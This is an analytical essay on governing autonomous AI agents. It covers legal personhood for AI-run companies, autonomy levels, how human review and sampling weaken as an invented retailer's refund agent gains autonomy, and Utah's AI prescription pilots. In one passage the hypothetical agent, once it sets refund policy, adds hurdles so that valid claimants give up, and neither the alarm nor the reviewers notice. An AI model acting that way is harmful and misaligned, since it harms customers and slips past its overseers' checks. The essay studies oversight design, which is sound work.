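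### Whether the new legal person is necessary

A legal person can hold rights and duties, so it can own property and be sued. Companies are legal persons, though nobody supposes they have feelings. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) stresses that the state creates corporate persons and can dissolve them, but only recognises the basic rights of human beings. Registering an AI-run company therefore wouldn't give its software a right to keep running.

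The best argument for separate legal status is that courts can't apply rules to an actor they can't identify. AI agents divide, merge and disappear, so after an accident the law would face the question "Which AI did it?", according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (2026). Corporations solved a similar problem for large groups of people by giving them one name and one pool of assets. *How to Count AIs* proposes a similar entity, the A-corp, which would connect the acts of many agents to a particular human owner. It also predicts that agents that need the A-corp's money for their goals would share control only with agents that have the same goals, so courts could treat the company as a single actor that responds to fines.

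The argument about fines holds only if copying the company is expensive. An agent that could move its goals and money to a sister company would have little reason to care about losing the first one. Supporters would therefore need both strict rules on transfers and something like Delaware's limits on ownership.

A simpler way to identify an agent is a register that connects it to an existing company, as a number plate connects a car to its owner without making the car a legal person. The presumptions about knowledge and intent in Delaware's draft, and its rule that agents keep signed records, could apply to every company that uses agents. Neither the register nor these rules would require an AI manager or a new limit on anyone's liability.

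Supporters can answer that limited liability has always encouraged people to try risky businesses, and that an inventor may not test an autonomous company if she could lose her house over one mistake. But she can already form an ordinary LLC, whose human managers remain personally responsible for their own wrongs and so have a reason to take care even when the company has little money. An AIC has no such managers. Robert Rhee, in *Do AIs Dream of Electric Duties?*, argues that nobody should run a firm without being subject to duty and accountability, and neither should a machine to which those duties can't apply. The draft puts duties on the member instead, but these are a poor substitute when the company has only one member and nobody else can enforce them.

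Some opponents worry more about political effects than unpaid claims. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, quoted in The Irish Times' *Argentina’s AI chief executives are a scary thought* (2026), warns of a country "whose people could in effect be ruled by non-human corporations". The newspaper's columnist replies that corporations already pursue profit regardless of the harm to human life. Even if that is true, a company with no human in charge may have nobody able to leak a document or refuse an order.

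The case for registering agents is therefore much stronger than the case for shielding the people who profit from them. If Delaware wants to test AI managers, it could keep the log, the presumptions and the power to dissolve, require insurance for harm to outsiders, and leave the member liable for whatever the insurance didn't cover. Few companies might apply on those terms, but the legislature would then at least learn how much of the risk they had expected other people to bear.

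## The tests applied to one workflow as its autonomy rises

Most companies will never apply to join a programme like Delaware's. They are more likely to give an agent slightly more freedom every few months until people decide very little, and each step may seem minor at the time. This section follows one ordinary task through those steps to show where a company would start to fail each test.

### Five roles for the user

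In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), three researchers at the University of Washington grade agents by what they leave the user to do:

1. An operator plans and directs the work, and the agent helps on request.
2. A collaborator shares the planning and the tasks with the agent, and can take over the agent's part at any time.
3. A consultant gives advice when the agent, which now leads the work, asks for it. The consultant can request changes but may have no way to take over.
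4. An approver hears from the agent only when it is stuck or needs consent for a consequential action.
5. An observer can read the agent's log and use an emergency off-switch, but has no other influence over the work.

On this scale, developers choose how much autonomy an agent has, whatever its ability. They can require a very capable agent to ask before every step, or let a simple one run alone all day. Feng and colleagues also separate autonomy from "agency", which depends partly on the tools an agent has. An agent that can only use a calculator has little agency even if nobody supervises it. The user can be another AI agent, so a workflow can have an approver without involving a person.

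They propose that an independent body test agents and certify the highest level at which each may operate. Giving an agent a new tool could invalidate its certificate. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for sorting a company's own agents by risk, adopts the same five levels and calls for stricter controls at the higher ones.

### A shop with 4,000 refund requests a day

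This example uses an invented retailer that sells household goods online and receives 4,000 refund requests a day, averaging £40 each, of which 3,400 are valid. Its refunds manager is the recorded owner of every refund decision, and the company has plenty of money. The payment system stops the AI agent from paying more than £500 on one claim or £200,000 in a day. An alarm alerts the manager if the share of refused claims becomes unusually high or low. The retailer needs the alarm because the spending limits protect only its own money and would not stop the agent from wrongly refusing every claim.

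At the operator stage, staff decide every claim and use the agent to look up orders or draft replies. A careful decision takes three minutes, so 4,000 decisions take 200 hours, or a day's work for 34 people at six hours each.

At the collaborator stage, the agent settles 3,000 routine claims, such as those for parcels the courier recorded as lost. Ten people settle the other 1,000, which takes 50 of their 60 hours. They spend the other ten hours checking 200 of the agent's decisions, and they can take over any claim.

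At the consultant stage, the agent handles every claim and asks for advice on about 200 a day, for example on whether a crack in a table is a manufacturing fault. The retailer now employs only two reviewers. Advising the agent takes ten of their twelve hours, which leaves time to check 40 other decisions.

At the approver stage, the agent stops asking for advice. The retailer still wants a person involved in every refund, so the two reviewers must approve all 4,000 decisions before they take effect.

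At the observer stage, the agent pays or refuses claims without approval. One reviewer reads a random sample afterwards, and the other decides appeals from customers whose claims the agent refused.

At the last stage, the agent also sets the refund policy, with instructions to keep refund costs down. It now has power over the rules, but it is no freer from supervision than before, because people were already only observers. The scale therefore has no level for this change.

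| Stage | Named person | Real power | Ability to pay | Limits and checks | Stop and correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Collaborator | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Consultant | Pass | Partial | Pass | Pass | Pass, with a fallback |
| Approver | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass, with a fallback |
| Observer | Pass | Partial | Pass | Pass | Pass, with a fallback |
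| AI sets the policy | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail | Doubtful |

### Why the verdicts change

Two columns are the same in every row. The manager's name stays in the register whatever the agent does, and the retailer's ability to pay depends on its money, not on who makes the decisions. A company that relied on either test alone would get no warning as the workflow became more autonomous.

The result of the real-power test changes first, at the consultant stage. The reviewers have enough time and a real say on the 200 claims the agent brings to them. Their power over the other 3,800 depends mostly on the agent asking for help when it needs it, and Feng and colleagues list when an agent should ask as an open problem. An agent that confidently mistakes a manufacturing fault for damage caused by the customer won't ask for help.

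At the approver stage, two reviewers with six hours each have an average of 10.8 seconds for each of the 4,000 decisions, while a careful decision takes 180 seconds. The retailer could truthfully tell a regulator that a person approves every refund, but the reviewers have too little time to judge them. Feng and colleagues point out that an agent that needs only a simple approval can be about as risky as one that acts alone.

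The retailer could pass at this stage by asking for fewer approvals. If only claims for more than £200 need approval, and there are 240 of them, the reviewers have three minutes for each. They would then have real power over 6% of the decisions, instead of almost no power over any of them.

Human reviewers regain some real power at the observer stage, even though the agent is more autonomous. If a fifth of the 600 customers who are refused each day appeal, one reviewer has three minutes for each of the 120 appeals and can order a refund. The appeals desk has to work outside the agent, because an observer in the strict sense could only switch the agent off. A customer with a valid claim is better off here than at the approver stage, where a reviewer looked at her file for only ten seconds. The recovery is partial because some people with good claims won't appeal. The comparison also shows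 a weakness in setting controls by autonomy level alone, since the stage with more human approvals gave customers less protection.

From the consultant stage onwards, the retailer passes the test of correction only if it has a fallback. If the manager switched off the agent, two reviewers could decide 240 claims a day, and 3,760 more would pile up daily. But the retailer could approve every claim for a while, an option that a bank with no loan officers doesn't have. Paying all 600 invalid claims would cost an extra £24,000 a day, or £168,000 for a week, and more if customers found out. A retailer that has set aside the money can afford to stop the agent and repair it.

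Three verdicts change when the agent takes over the policy. Suppose it begins to require a second photograph of every damaged item, and a tenth of the people with valid claims, 340 a day, give up. The retailer saves £13,600 a day, or nearly £5 million a year, at their expense. The alarm stays silent because the agent hasn't refused their claims. A reviewer who compares decisions with the policy finds nothing wrong, however many she reads, because the agent wrote the policy too.

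The limits and checks therefore fail, and nobody who answers for the policy chose it. The manager still has an off-switch, but she may not notice she needs it until customers complain to the press or a regulator. She could keep the last policy people wrote and have a reviewer apply it to 50 requests a day, including abandoned ones. It would be simpler to let the agent propose policies but not adopt them. Policy changes are rare enough for the manager to spend a whole day on each.

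A company can also reach this stage by accident. Elsayed and Jones interviewed ten specialists about how companies govern AI agents and found that agents usually have the access rights of the people who created them (*Agentic Explainability at Scale*, 2026). If the refunds manager set up the agent from her own account, and that account can edit the policy, the agent can edit it too.

### What a sample can find

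At the observer stage, the retailer has to decide how many claims its reviewers should read. Suppose 1% of the agent's decisions are wrong, or 40 a day. The chance that a random sample of n decisions contains at least one error is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. For a sample of 50 this is about 39%, so on most days the reviewer would see no errors. To have a 95% chance of including at least one error, the sample must contain 299 decisions.

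If both reviewers worked on the sample, they would have about 2.4 minutes for each of the 299 items. If one were busy with appeals, the other could read 150 a day at that pace and would need two days to finish, by which time the agent would have made about 80 mistakes.

These figures assume that the reviewer recognises every error she sees. If she recognises only half of them, her chance of catching one in a sample of 50 falls to about 22%, and she would have to review 598 decisions for a 95% chance. The evidence on hurried reviewers suggests that she would probably miss more of the errors if she read twice as many decisions in the same time.

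A reviewer recognises an error more easily when there is something to compare it with. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) reports an experiment in which an AI reviewer checked short financial briefs containing planted errors. Each lookup showed the reviewer one line from a company's published accounts. With one lookup it caught 32% of the errors, about twice as many as a random lookup would, and with nine it caught them all. It missed errors only where it hadn't looked, because a wrong figure plainly differs from the published one. The experiment did not test human reviewers.

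Some refund errors are hard to detect from the file alone. If the agent refused a claim as too late, the reviewer can check by comparing two dates. But if it refused to pay for a broken lamp, no document shows whether the lamp broke during delivery or in the customer's home, so the reviewer may have to call the customer to find out.

Customers appeal when the agent wrongly refuses them a refund, but hardly anyone reports a refund they shouldn't have received. The sample therefore has to catch most of the wrong payments.

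### Larger and less reversible losses

Whether a decision is worth reviewing depends on what an error would cost. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives a review rule for software that reads financial documents, and the rule also works for refunds. Let q be the probability that the agent is right, L the loss from an error, c the cost of a review, and r the probability that the decision is still wrong after review. On average, accepting the decision without review costs (1 − q)L and reviewing it costs c + rL, so review is cheaper when q < 1 − r − c/L.

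Suppose the agent is right 99% of the time, a review costs £1, and 0.5% of decisions are still wrong after review. For a £40 claim, accepting the agent's decision costs 40p on average and reviewing it costs £1.20. For a £400 claim, the costs are £4 and £3, so a review is worthwhile. The two options cost the same at £200, which is a good reason to set the approval threshold there. Reviewers with 10.8 seconds per claim may well leave as many errors as the agent makes, in which case a review isn't worth its cost for a claim of any size.

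The loss can exceed the price of the goods. A customer who wants £30 back for a kettle may mention that it caught fire. The agent might correctly refund the £30 and close the case while the shop keeps selling that model. If overlooking such a warning could cause £50,000 of damage, a £1 review reduces the expected loss by £250 at the same error rates. The retailer therefore has to select claims for review by what customers write as well as by price.

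Several verdicts at the observer stage change for dangerous products. An appeal gives no real power over a fire that has already happened, and a £500 payment limit doesn't limit the damage. The retailer can pay for a new kitchen but can't make up for a death. Eighty mistakes in two days may be tolerable with lamps, but not with kettles that catch fire. The named-person test gives the same verdict, because the refunds manager is still on record as the owner. A person should read these claims before the agent closes them, even if the agent handles everything else alone.

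As with the bank's loans, the retailer can correct a wrong refusal later but may never recover a wrong payment. It could sensibly require approval for large payments but review large refusals only on appeal. However, a late refund does not fully correct the mistake for some customers, who need the money this week.

Many executives seem to prefer automatic limits to human review. Elsayed and Jones, who work for the AI governance company Credo AI, also report a survey of 370 executives in which about 80% rated safeguards that automatically block an agent from breaking policy as critical or highly critical. In the interviews, specialists worried about agents that could change records or settings, because the company might be unable to undo the harm. One insisted that a human validate any change to machinery settings before an agent made it.

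### Utah's AI acne prescriptions

Utah is letting a company take a medical task through similar stages with real patients. On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which an AI system prescribes acne treatments. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that patients pay $4.99, answer health questions and upload photographs of their faces. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the system is for adults without severe acne and can choose only from preapproved topical treatments.

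In the first stage, a physician must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out. In the second, which covers up to about 500 patients, the system prescribes directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards. In the third, a physician reviews only a sample. Accounts of the timing differ. ASCO AI in Oncology reports daily reviews in the second stage and weekly samples in the third. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), which quotes the company, reports reviews at least weekly in the second stage. For the third, it reports a monthly review of a 10% sample, plus every case with a side effect or a referral to a physician.

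So the physicians start as approvers and move towards being observers, although they can still change a patient's treatment. To move to the next stage, Nolla needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. The invented retailer needed nobody's permission to advance, and could do it just to save on wages.

Nolla's pilot does well on most of the tests. Every prescription goes out under the licence of a physician who oversees the system, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The company must self-insure or carry malpractice insurance that covers the AI. The *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars the company from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for physical or medical harm. The list of permitted treatments limits what the system can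 do, and the state can end the pilot at any time. Patients could then go back to ordinary doctors, so Utah has the fallback that a company loses when it dismisses its staff.

Real power is harder to judge. In the first stage, the physicians can reject a prescription before the patient receives it. By the third, every prescription carries a physician's name, but physicians may read only a tenth of them. If the system writes 500 prescriptions in a month, a 10% sample contains 50, so a fault that affects 1% of patients has only about a 39% chance of appearing in it. That may be acceptable for a skin cream, because a patient with a rash can stop using it and message a physician, but not for a drug that could cause lasting damage before anyone noticed.

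The conditions for advancing are also less demanding than they look. Nolla had already reported more than 96% agreement between clinicians and its system, which is slightly above the 95% target. A serious reaction that affects one patient in 100 has about a 37% chance of not occurring among the first 100 patients. That chance falls below 1% after 500 patients, so the absence of such a reaction would be better evidence then. Nolla's chief medical adviser told KSL that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand. Those tests help show whether its recommendations are accurate, but they don't necessarily show how patients react to the treatment.

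In an earlier Utah pilot, Doctronic's AI system renews existing prescriptions. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board signed a letter urging the state to suspend it. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing refused in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), partly because a physician was still reviewing every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. That was a good reason to let the first phase continue, but it won't apply once the system renews prescriptions without prior approval.

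The board could only advise and could not stop the pilot. But the state has changed the rule for moving to the second phase. Under the original rule, Doctronic qualified after 250 renewals in total, nearly all of which could have been for one common type of drug. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, each group of medicines must now reach 250 separately, and the state has removed two drugs from the list. The same agent can therefore act alone for one medicine while a physician still approves every renewal of another.
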